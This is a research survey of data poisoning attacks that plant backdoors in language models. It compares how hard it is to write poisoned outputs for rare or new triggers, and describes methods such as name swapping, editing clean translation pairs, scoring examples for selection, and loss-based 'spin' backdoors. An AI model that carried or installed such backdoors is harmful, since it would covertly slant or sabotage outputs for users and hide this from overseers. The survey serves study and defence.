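# Data poisoning as a route to backdoors in language models: rare triggers and the cost of writing poisoned outputs

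## Data poisoning, backdoors and what an attacker has to supply

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on the data behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a name, a string of characters or a whole topic. For example, a language model with a backdoor might summarise news articles accurately but write flattering summaries of any article that mentions a particular company, whose name is the trigger.

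Backdoor poisoning began with image classifiers. The attacker stamped a small pattern of pixels onto some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label, and the trained classifier then assigned that label to any picture with the pattern. Such examples take almost no effort to make because the attacker can reuse the same pattern and label. With a language model, the attacker may want a whole text that suits the input, so a person or a program has to write one for every example. Much of what an attacker can do with training data alone depends on how hard it is to produce these texts for different triggers.

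### How developers train a language model, and where outsiders' text gets in

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of this work for one family of models. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to adapt them to long documents. The result is a base model, which, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), treats an instruction as text to complete and not as a command.

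Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Some developers train a separate reward model on these pairs, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Others train the language model on the pairs directly. A final round of reinforcement learning may follow, with a rule-based checker in place of the reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Post-training needs far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse Olmo 3's recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

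Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to reach, because they write the web pages it comes from. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a very large literature assumed an attacker with access to the training set, and they examined whether anyone could get that access. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, which each developer downloads afresh. A page can change after the list is compiled, and anyone can buy its domain if it has expired. They calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. Other datasets are periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, and a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is taken, including an edit that a moderator reverts minutes later. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets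 in the study, and six adopted integrity checks. At the time they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Post-training data is harder for an attacker to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "usually privately curated and safe" and confines its attacker to the pretraining corpus. That seems right for a company that writes its own examples, but less so in general. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that an adversary could become one, though it adds that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Preference data can come from upvotes on Reddit. About one in seven of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples (302,406) derive from WildChat, a collection of conversations between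 members of the public and a chatbot. A stranger can contribute to such a collection, but only by writing prompts, because the chatbot writes the replies.

### Poisoned examples and how to measure their effect

A poisoned example links the trigger to the target output, which the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the set of poisoned examples as $\{(\mathcal{T}(x), y_{\text{adv}})\}$, where $x$ is an ordinary input, $\mathcal{T}$ is the operation that inserts the trigger, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's chosen output. In fine-tuning data, the trigger goes in the prompt and the target output in the response. A pretraining document has no separate fields for these, so the attacker puts both in one text. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned document contained ordinary prose,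 then the trigger, then random tokens, and the model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Most clean (unpoisoned) examples do not contain the trigger, but when the trigger is a real name, some contain it with normal content. For example, if the attacker picks a product's name, an honest review of that product may contain the trigger.

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. As datasets grow, the same count becomes a smaller rate. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for their model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Hu and colleagues use rates instead, usually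 0.1%, which in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is about 100 million poisoned tokens.

Lowering the share of poisoned data can sometimes strengthen an attack. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model only on poisoned examples, all with the same triggering instruction. It gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When they mixed in similar examples without the trigger, until poison made up a fifth of the data, the rate of misaligned answers with the trigger present rose to 16%. Their explanation is that when every example has the trigger, the data doesn't link the behaviour to the trigger in particular, and the contrasting examples provide that link. They built these datasets for the purpose, so the effect may be uncommon elsewhere, but it is a reason not to treat the poison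 rate as a simple measure of an attack's strength.

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. It depends heavily on how many tries the experimenters allow. Hu and colleagues trained models to operate a computer through typed commands, and for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, they report a success rate of 92.7% with one of their triggers. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one run contained the malicious command. If the chance of success on one run were $p$ for every prompt, the measured rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a $p$ of only 8% would give a rate of 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs just one success. That is fair for a command that gives the attacker control of a machine, but the measure would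 be a poor one for slanted summaries, where one success in 32 achieves little for the attacker.

A backdoored model must also behave normally when the trigger is absent, or the developer will notice. Souly and colleagues therefore measure clean accuracy, the share of outputs that are normal when there is no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy, the share that are normal when the prompt contains a string that only resembles the trigger. Hu and colleagues found the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples on prompts without the trigger, and their poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests of ability.

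### Three kinds of access

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats control of the training data, the model and the source code as separate attacker capabilities. How much text an attacker has to write depends on which of these they control.

Some attackers can only add data. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who inserts documents at random positions in the pretraining corpus, without knowing the model's architecture, the rest of the data or how the developer will later turn the model into an agent. *Mithridates* (2023), which covers auditing training pipelines, also assumes an attacker who controls part of the data, and excludes attacks on the training infrastructure.

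An attacker who controls the training process is much better placed. This could be an outside firm that trains models for others, a case that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes, or someone who has slipped code into a library the developer uses. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) demonstrates the second kind of attack. The attacker's code changed how the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, was calculated. It also created poisoned inputs during training, so the attacker never needed to see the data. One backdoor installed this way made a model classify every review containing a certain name as positive. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) extends the idea from models that label text to models that write it, such as a summariser that puts a positive spin on any article mentioning a chosen name. During training,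 a second model, a sentiment classifier, scored the summariser's output, and the score went into the loss. The attacker therefore needed only a way to recognise positive summaries, and nobody had to write them.

An attacker can also backdoor a model by any means and offer it to others as a finished product. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction that stays dormant until the trigger phrase appears. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as separate routes to malicious code execution by coding agents.

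An attacker who controls the training process or the whole model can use a classifier to push the model's outputs in the desired direction. An attacker who can only add data can't do this, and has to include the desired text in that data for the model to learn from. The work of writing the text therefore falls mainly on this kind of attacker.

### Natural and planted triggers

A natural trigger is text that ordinary users write themselves, such as the name of a product that a company will launch next spring. A planted trigger is an unusual string, such as a meaningless run of characters, that the attacker must put into the model's input when the model is in use, for instance through a web page that an agent will read. The two look much alike at training time because both are rare in the data. Nobody writes the string, and hardly anybody has written the product's name yet. Once the product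 is out, users set off the backdoor whenever they type its name in a question or paste in an article that mentions it, with no further effort from the attacker.

A backdoor attack requires control of both training data and test data if the trigger is planted, but not if it occurs naturally. NIST's taxonomy applies this requirement to backdoor attacks in general and calls them the only attacks in the literature that have it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already described natural triggers in 2020. In their "semantic" backdoors, the trigger occurs in some inputs that the attacker never touches, such as a sentence with a certain combination of words or a photograph of a car in a rare colour. They added that inputs with the trigger should be a small part of what the model handles, because its proper task conflicts with the attacker's on those inputs and it cannot be accurate on both. A common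 word would therefore make a bad trigger, but a new name could work because it starts out rare.

Hu and colleagues tested both sorts of trigger with the same training pipeline. The planted trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks. The natural one was a family of file paths that contained a company's name and would be expected on that company's own machines. After all the post-training, the largest model's backdoor success rate was 92.7% with the file paths and 10.5% with the punctuation marks. The marks had been placed inside a pasted excerpt, such as a chat message or part of a log, but inserting them at a random point in the task raised the rate only to 12.5%. The result comes from one pair of triggers, and a family of readable paths differs from a fixed row of symbols in more ways than who supplies it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that natural triggers, which are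 more convenient for an attacker, produce weaker backdoors.

### The four requirements

An attacker with only data access first needs inputs that contain the trigger. These take no effort to make if the trigger is a meaningless string, since it can go into any text. A new product name takes more care to place if the surrounding text has to make sense.

Each of those inputs needs a target output. In the gibberish attack, a random number generator supplied it. A summary that favours the product also has to fit the article.

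The model needs enough of both to learn the link. *Mithridates* notes that the attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data they compromise, because platforms moderate posts and data collectors may cap how much they take from one source. The attacker also has an authoring cost, the labour or money of producing the examples, which rises with their number.

Finally, an attacker needs a way to get both the trigger and the output into the training set. In Carlini and colleagues' study, the buyer of an expired domain could change the picture but not its caption, which stayed in the published list. Similarly, people who contribute chatbot conversations don't control the replies. A page on the open web suits an attacker better because its author controls every word.

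Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued in 2021 that the attacker's obstacle is obtaining the target outputs. In their view, no existing texts take the desired line on a new politician or product, and the attacker must write them by hand because generating them automatically is the goal of the attack. That may no longer hold now that anyone can rent a capable text generator for very little money.

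## Fixed outputs and outputs that depend on the input

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument is about outputs such as favourable summaries. For many other backdoors, a few lines of code can produce the target outputs, even when the trigger is obscure. Ordered from least to most effort to produce, the attacker may want a changed label, a fixed or random string, a substituted word, or a whole text that fits its input. As an example, the trigger could be the Velbrook, an invented electric bicycle that nobody has written about yet.

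### Labels

A classifier's output is one label from a short list, so the attacker has no output text to write. Suppose the attacker wants a customer-review classifier to label every review of the Velbrook as positive. Each poisoned example is a negative review containing the name, labeled "positive". Software can make these reviews by inserting the name into old complaints about other things.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used examples made in this way for the backdoor they installed through the training code in 2020, with a person's name as the trigger. With the backdoor, the model classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, up from 53%. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, got a similar result with data alone, by adding examples to a training set of about 67,000. For each of three trigger phrases, one of them the title of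 a James Bond film, they wrote 50 negative sentences by hand and labelled them positive. The model then misclassified every negative test sentence that contained the phrase. They could probably have made the poisoned sentences by swapping the phrase into existing ones, as they did for the test sentences.

Poisoned labels that change with the input take little work to produce if a simple rule gives the target for each input. In another of the 2020 experiments, a classifier read handwritten two-digit numbers. One trigger made it output the sum of the digits and another made it output their product, so an image of 73 gave 10 or 21. The attack code calculated each target from the correct label, and both backdoors worked about 95% of the time. A third backdoor made a model that counts faces identify particular people. Arithmetic can't produce a person's identity, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov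 note that the attacker's code would have to read it from the photograph's metadata or run a classifier of its own.

### Fixed strings and random text

When the model writes text, the attacker can still use one fixed string in every poisoned example. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that handle both images and text, includes two such targets. One is a preset refusal, and the other is a suffix, such as an advertisement, added to an otherwise normal answer. A model with the Velbrook as its trigger might refuse all questions about the bicycle, or answer them properly and add a slogan. The attacker writes the refusal or the slogan once, and can adapt the normal answers that precede the slogan from an existing dataset.

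Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, replaced 200 of 1,000 coding examples with copies of a single prompt and response, so they had to write only one poisoned example. The response was a short encryption program with a random key built into it, and an attacker who knew the key could exploit the program. After fine-tuning, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, reproduced all of a 100-character key in the two settings that allowed the most change to the model. When the key had 1,000 characters, the model got at most 59 of them right. A program can generate a long key as easily as a short one, so the limit here was how much the model could memorize.

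An attacker who wants the model to output random text doesn't have to write anything. Souly and colleagues copied even the ordinary prose in their gibberish documents from a public collection of text. A program could assemble the whole set just as quickly whether the trigger was "Velbrook" or a household name.

The weakness of fixed outputs is that they ignore the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) point out in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, the first version of their work on spin, that inserting long fixed strings destroys the accuracy of models that summarise or translate. A stock refusal would be enough for an attacker who wanted to make a chatbot useless to Velbrook owners, but an attacker who wanted to improve the bicycle's reputation would gain little from a summariser that printed the same paragraph of praise under every article.

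### Substituted words

A substitution changes one word or phrase and leaves the rest of the output alone. Wallace and colleagues made a German-to-English translator turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". They edited 50 German-English sentence pairs by hand so that the German mentioned iced coffee and the English mentioned hot coffee, then tested the trained model on 36 new sentences. The model made the mistake every time once the training data contained more than 30 of the edited pairs. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) describes the same sort of attack on the name of a person, company or product. The attacker picks a malicious word for the translator to use when translating that name, and the translator should work as well as before on everything else.

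A rival of the Velbrook's maker might want a translation model to replace the Velbrook's name with the name of the rival's bicycle. Each poisoned example would pair a sentence about the Velbrook with a translation that names the other bicycle. Given suitable pairs of sentences, find-and-replace can produce these examples, though in some languages a new noun also changes the words around it. The outputs take little work to write because nearly all of each one is an ordinary translation, which somebody could have written without knowing about the attack. This also limits what the attacker can achieve, because anyone who reads both languages can see that the name is wrong.

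### Texts that must fit the input

Now suppose the Velbrook's maker wants a summariser that favours the bicycle. One article reports a recall over faulty brakes, another reports good sales, and a third compares the bicycle with four competitors. Each article needs its own summary, which must favour the bicycle but stay close enough to the article to pass as a summary. The summary of the recall might emphasise how quickly the company acted. Find-and-replace can't write that summary, because what to emphasise depends on the article.

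Some opinionated text is easier to produce. Wallace and colleagues wrote 100 hostile statements about the iPhone to try to make a language model write negative sentences after the words "Apple iPhone". The statements had to make sense but did not have to match any article, so a template with a few slots could probably have produced passable ones. The model was still harder to poison than a classifier. It began to write negative sentences only when the training data contained at least 50 of the statements.

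Poisoned outputs are harder to write when they have to fit into a conversation. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned the training data of chatbots that guide a user over many turns, as in counselling. They kept the original dialogue around each poisoned reply, including the user's next message, so the reply had to carry the attacker's message, follow from what the user had just said and lead naturally to what the user said next. A language model proposed eight rewrites of the original reply, and a second model, which represents the meaning of sentences as numbers, scored how well each rewrite carried the message and fit the dialogue. The simplest of the three attacks needed one such reply per dialogue and the most ambitious needed 15, so a count of poisoned examples can greatly understate the amount of writing.

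### The meta-backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov formally defined this difference in 2020. In their definition, a backdoored model has a main task $m: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, which maps inputs to correct outputs, and a backdoor task $m^*: \mathcal{X}^* \to \mathcal{Y}^*$, which maps inputs with the trigger to the attacker's outputs. A function $\nu$ computes each backdoor target, $y^* = \nu(x, y)$, from the input $x$ and its correct output $y$. It always returns the same value for a flipped label, and it computes a sum for the handwritten digits. In both cases the attacker knows during training exactly what the model should produce.

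For favourable summaries, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced the known output with a test:

$$t^*_{meta}: \mathcal{Y} \to \{0,1\}$$

The test returns 1 if an output serves the attacker's aim and 0 if it doesn't. The model must pass the test on inputs with the trigger while still doing its main task well. For example, a summary must be positive and still summarise the article decently. This is called a meta-backdoor. It generalises the older definition, in which the test only checks whether the output is the one the attacker chose in advance.

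A model can meet both demands only if the main task leaves some choice of output. The attacker needs at least one $y$ with $t^*_{meta}(y) = 1$ in $A(x)$, the set of acceptable outputs for an input $x$. If $A(x)$ contains only one answer and it passes the test, the attacker has nothing to change. If it fails, any output that passes is wrong. A meta-backdoor is therefore impossible in a classifier, which cannot correctly label a scathing review of the Velbrook and also call it positive. It is also impossible in part-of-speech tagging, where the program marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, because only one sequence of tags is right. Summaries, translations and replies in conversation usually have many acceptable versions.

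Even in those tasks, some inputs don't allow the output the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that some news stories are too negative for any summary to be both coherent and positive. In their main experiment, on BBC articles, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries from 41% to 65%, so about a third were still negative. They also attribute some of the failures to the trigger's position in the article. The summaries kept most of their quality, with a standard score for word overlap with a human-written summary falling from 41.7 to 40.2. In German-to-English translation, sentiment shifted about as much, but the corresponding accuracy score fell much further, from 39.4 to 32.1. Part of the reason may be that, as Wallace and colleagues had remarked, translation comes much closer than other language tasks to having one right answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves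 say the score fell further because the texts were short, so one changed word mattered more, and because they had to insert the trigger more crudely.

### Checking whether an output serves the attacker

Checking a fixed output is easy. Lin and colleagues counted the characters that matched the key, and Wallace and colleagues looked for the exact phrase "hot coffee". A favourable summary has no single correct text to compare it with, and a search for positive words would miss a summary that favours the Velbrook's maker only through its choice of facts. Checking it requires judging its meaning, which for thousands of outputs in practice means using another model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of each answer from 0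 to 10.

These checks are much rougher than comparing strings. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's examples of positive spin is a summary about "a badass lion" that has escaped from a national park. In another, from the paper's first version, the ordinary summary says the price of a company takeover was undisclosed, while the spun summary says it was £1.5 billion. A sentiment test uses only the output, so it can't detect a mistake like that. The word-overlap score can easily miss it too, since it doesn't measure truth.

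A model's answers may also be close to what an attacker wants before any attack. Das and colleagues rated answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with lower scores being more positive, and Llama 2 scored 0.13 without a backdoor. Their negative backdoors raised the score to as much as 0.61, but their best positive ones only lowered it to 0.10. The small drop can't be due to too little poison, because they controlled the training and in some runs poisoned all of the data. They note that the model's answers were already quite positive. If that holds for newer chatbots, the Velbrook's maker might gain less from a backdoor than a competitor who wanted to damage the bicycle's reputation.

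### What a rare trigger adds to the cost

A test like this can rank two summaries, but an attacker with access only to the data still has to obtain them, and the rarity of the trigger affects how hard that is. For labels, refusals and gibberish, rarity makes almost no difference to the effort required, because a program can insert "Velbrook" into existing text and attach the same output it would use for a famous brand. Rarity matters somewhat more for a substituted word, since the attacker needs sentences in which the name makes sense.

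A trigger's fame matters most when the attacker wants text that takes a side. Admirers and critics of a well-known product have already written a great deal about it, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that an attacker can train a model on such writing where it exists in bulk. Nobody has praised the Velbrook, and there are no articles about it to summarise. But even when there are plenty of articles about a politician, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe, the attacker still has to write a positive summary for each one.

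## Reusing existing text, and why a new name has none

An attacker doesn't have to write poisoned outputs if suitable text already exists. Researchers have trained models on writing that already has the desired slant, edited copies of clean examples, replaced another name with the trigger, and selected the most useful examples from existing datasets. The first two methods need text about the trigger, which an attacker doesn't have for a new name like the Velbrook. Replacing names provides plenty of inputs even for such a name, but the outputs paired with them keep their original tone. Selecting examples helps only if there are already examples to select from.

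### Writing that already has the desired slant

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. One task was to write a medium-length story that fits a given worldview from a prompt as short as a headline. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, GPT-3 did this well, and fine-tuning made the results consistent. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) quotes Andrew Lohn of CSET as saying that after half an hour of fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset, "all of a sudden, GPT was now a New York Times writer".

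Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite the CSET work as an example of an attack that needs a large amount of slanted text. Lohn's account suggests that a modest amount can be enough, but a new name like the Velbrook has none. Its maker could try a broader slant, for example by using the archive of a magazine that is enthusiastic about electric bicycles in general. A model trained on that archive might well praise the Velbrook, but it would praise competitors too, so this wouldn't be a backdoor tied to one name.

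Slanted text can influence a model without an attack if the text is abundant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that Chinese outlets had published on the central government's orders, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched for long runs of the same words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from web crawls. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text entered the dataset through copies elsewhere on the web.

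Waight and colleagues also tested how such text affects a model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on articles scripted by the state, and then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and random Chinese web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less. Commercial models seem to have learned from similar text. When given the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete substantially more.

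Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but add that it doesn't require intent. It requires a large amount of text, which the state had already paid for to reach human readers. A government that directs newspapers could probably produce thousands of articles about a new leader within weeks, so it could soon make up for the lack of existing text about a new name. A bicycle company, which has no newspapers to direct, would have to pay for every article.

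### The Pravda network and gaps in web coverage

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, reuses text on a very large scale. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its roughly 150 sites produce no original content and instead collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It relies heavily on machine translation and has targeted more than eighty countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Each article must take almost no work to write, but the network can only repeat what somebody else has already written.

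In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. A chatbot can repeat a website's claim because the page was in its training data or because it found the page through a web search while answering. Only the first is data poisoning, and many people took the report as evidence of it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing about the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search.

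In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

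All 34 citations appeared in answers about obscure claims. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14, and the other 20 came from prompts that Alyukov and colleagues wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published so little that poor ones dominate the search results. They argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the models, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

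That argument is persuasive about search but weaker about training. A model could also have learned an obscure claim from training data in which few other texts covered it, and the audit wasn't designed to separate the effects of search and training. Alyukov and colleagues call the audit preliminary and can't rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, but they think it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to gaps in coverage and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Pravda material could plausibly reach training data, since DFRLab reports that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda pages as sources. But that doesn't show that a model has learned anything from them, and no evidence in the Pravda case is as direct as Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2.

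A new product is an extreme case of a data void. An attacker has no existing text about it to copy, but the first page published about it has no competition in search results. If the Velbrook's maker put one favourable page online before the launch, a chatbot with web search might repeat it on the first day, without any poisoning. The effect would probably fade once independent reviews appeared. A backdoor could last longer, because it would also affect how the model summarised those reviews.

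### Edited copies of clean examples

An attacker who wants to change only a word or two can start from a clean example and edit it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, did this for German-to-English translation. They wanted the model to translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees", and the German for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". They took a clean pair of sentences $(x^c, y^c)$ and kept the German sentence, so $x^p = x^c$. They made the English sentence $y^p$ by replacing the correct translation $t^c$ in $y^c$ with the malicious one, $t^m$.

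Adding the phrases to just any pair of sentences would often have produced nonsense, which software that collects translations from the web tends to discard. An edited copy keeps nearly all the quality of the original. When Xu and colleagues placed edited pairs in bilingual news pages, one widely used collection program accepted them almost as often as unedited ones.

The method depends on finding clean pairs. Xu and colleagues searched seven collections of translated text containing about 105 million sentence pairs. After removing duplicates, pairs in the wrong language and pairs that already contained the malicious word, they had 15,296 pairs for "immigrant" (about one in 6,900) but only 256 for "help refugee" (about one in 410,000), even though refugees had been in the news for years.

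They kept all 256 pairs for testing, so they needed others to make the poison. They searched about 860 million more sentences, this time in English only, for "help refugee" or "help refugees". A strong translation model turned the matches into German, which gave them 4,220 more pairs after cleaning. In these pairs, the English output was real text and the German input was machine-made. An ordinary translator was good enough because the German only had to match the English, not serve the attacker's aim. This method still needs an existing English sentence that contains the right phrase, and there are none about the Velbrook.

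Xu and colleagues collected thousands of pairs to test attacks of many sizes. A few dozen were enough in their smaller experiments, so an attacker could use a phrase even rarer than "help refugees". They also attacked ten names, including Google, Stanford University, Mozart and Albert Einstein. For each name they drew 32 clean pairs to edit and 1,000 more for testing. All ten names are famous, and it would be hard to find a thousand translated sentences about an obscure name.

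One of their experiments made the trigger new to the model, but not to the attacker. To imitate a new topic or a rising politician, they removed every clean pair for the trigger from the training set, which for "immigrant" meant 33 pairs out of about 197,000. The model was therefore trained on the phrase only in poisoned examples. The attacker still had thousands of pairs from other collections to copy and edit, which would not exist for a name that really was new.

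### Swapping in a new name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed articles that mentioned their trigger, each with a summary, and made them from an existing dataset. Their simpler method replaced a random word in the article with the trigger and left the summary unchanged. This made the articles ungrammatical. It also taught the model never to mention the trigger in a summary, because no summary in the training data did.

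Their better method, "smart replace", finds a name that appears in both the article and its summary and replaces it with the trigger in both. Suppose an article and its summary both report that a carmaker has recalled a model called the Ardenne over faulty brakes. The swap changes the name to the Velbrook in both texts, but the summary still reports a recall over faulty brakes. Smart replace produced 65% positive summaries, slightly more than the 60.5% from random replacement. They couldn't use it for translation, where the name may be written differently in the two languages, so they used random replacement instead.

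The formula that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training code minimised shows how much of the work the swapped summaries did:

$$\ell = \alpha L_t^{x,y} + (1-\alpha)L_{meta}^{x^*,z} + \frac{1}{c}\left(\alpha L_t^{x^*,\tilde{y}} + (1-\alpha)L_{meta}^{x,\bar{z}}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the original article and summary, $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the same texts after the swap, $z$ is the label "positive" and $\bar{z}$ is the opposite label. Each $L_t$ is small when the model's summary is close to the given one, and each $L_{meta}$ is small when the sentiment classifier assigns the given label. The numbers $\alpha$ and $c$ weight the terms. Only $L_{meta}^{x^*,z}$ trains the model to be positive about the trigger, and it uses the swapped article but no written summary. The swapped summary $\tilde{y}$ appears only in $L_t^{x^*,\tilde{y}}$, which trains the model to keep summarising normally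 when the name is present.

An attacker who can only add data can't put a classifier in the training code, so they can use only the swapped pairs from this method. On their own, these pairs are clean examples and would teach a model to summarise news about the Velbrook honestly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that $\tilde{y}$ doesn't necessarily meet the attacker's aim. Swapping therefore provides the inputs but not the poisoned outputs.

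It solves that half of the problem for any name. In tests of different triggers, how well known the trigger was made no consistent difference. With three invented names, such as "Marsha Mellow", between 63% and 69% of summaries were positive, compared with 41% without the attack. The rate was about 70% for three common single words, including "Twitter" and "Mercedes", 50% to 71% for rare real names, and only about 52% for common pairs of words.

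### Picking examples out of existing datasets

Some examples influence a model more than others, so an attacker with many candidates can choose the best. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, did this with models that follow written instructions. In their main experiment, they wanted the models to classify any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They gave each candidate text a score:

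$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{POS} \mid x))$$

The count is the number of times the trigger appears in the text $x$. The attacker trains a separate model to estimate $p(\text{POS} \mid x)$, the probability that the text is positive. Norm rescales both quantities to between 0 and 1. A text scores highly if it repeats the name often and the attacker's model gives it a low probability of being positive. Training on such a text with the label "positive" strongly pushes the poisoned model to associate the name with that label.

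In one version of the attack, Wan and colleagues changed the labels of negative texts. With 100 such examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, across 13 tasks it had not been trained on. In the other version, they used only correctly labeled positive texts, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The model then misclassified 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. This version took some manual work, because they had to remove many of the highest-scoring texts, which were mislabeled in the original dataset.

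With 100 relabelled examples, choosing at random did better than choosing by score on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on detecting toxic comments (37.7% against 70.7%). Wan and colleagues preferred the score because its effect spread to more kinds of task.

Wan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they created their large body of writing about James Bond by name swapping. A program found names in existing datasets and replaced them with the trigger. They could have done the same for the Velbrook, perhaps replacing product names instead of people's names, so selection doesn't depend on the trigger's fame either. But selection, like swapping, didn't solve the problem of producing the harder outputs. When Wan and colleagues attacked tasks such as summarising and translating, they set each poisoned output to a random word or the trigger phrase. Repeating the trigger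 phrase lowered the models' scores by 39 points on average, compared with 20 for random words, but neither kind of output had to fit the input.

### Renaming old praise

There is a fairly obvious objection to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Although nobody has praised the Velbrook, people have praised thousands of other bicycles, and an attacker could collect favourable reviews of an older one and replace its name with the Velbrook's. Unlike a swapped news summary, a renamed review already has the tone the attacker wants.

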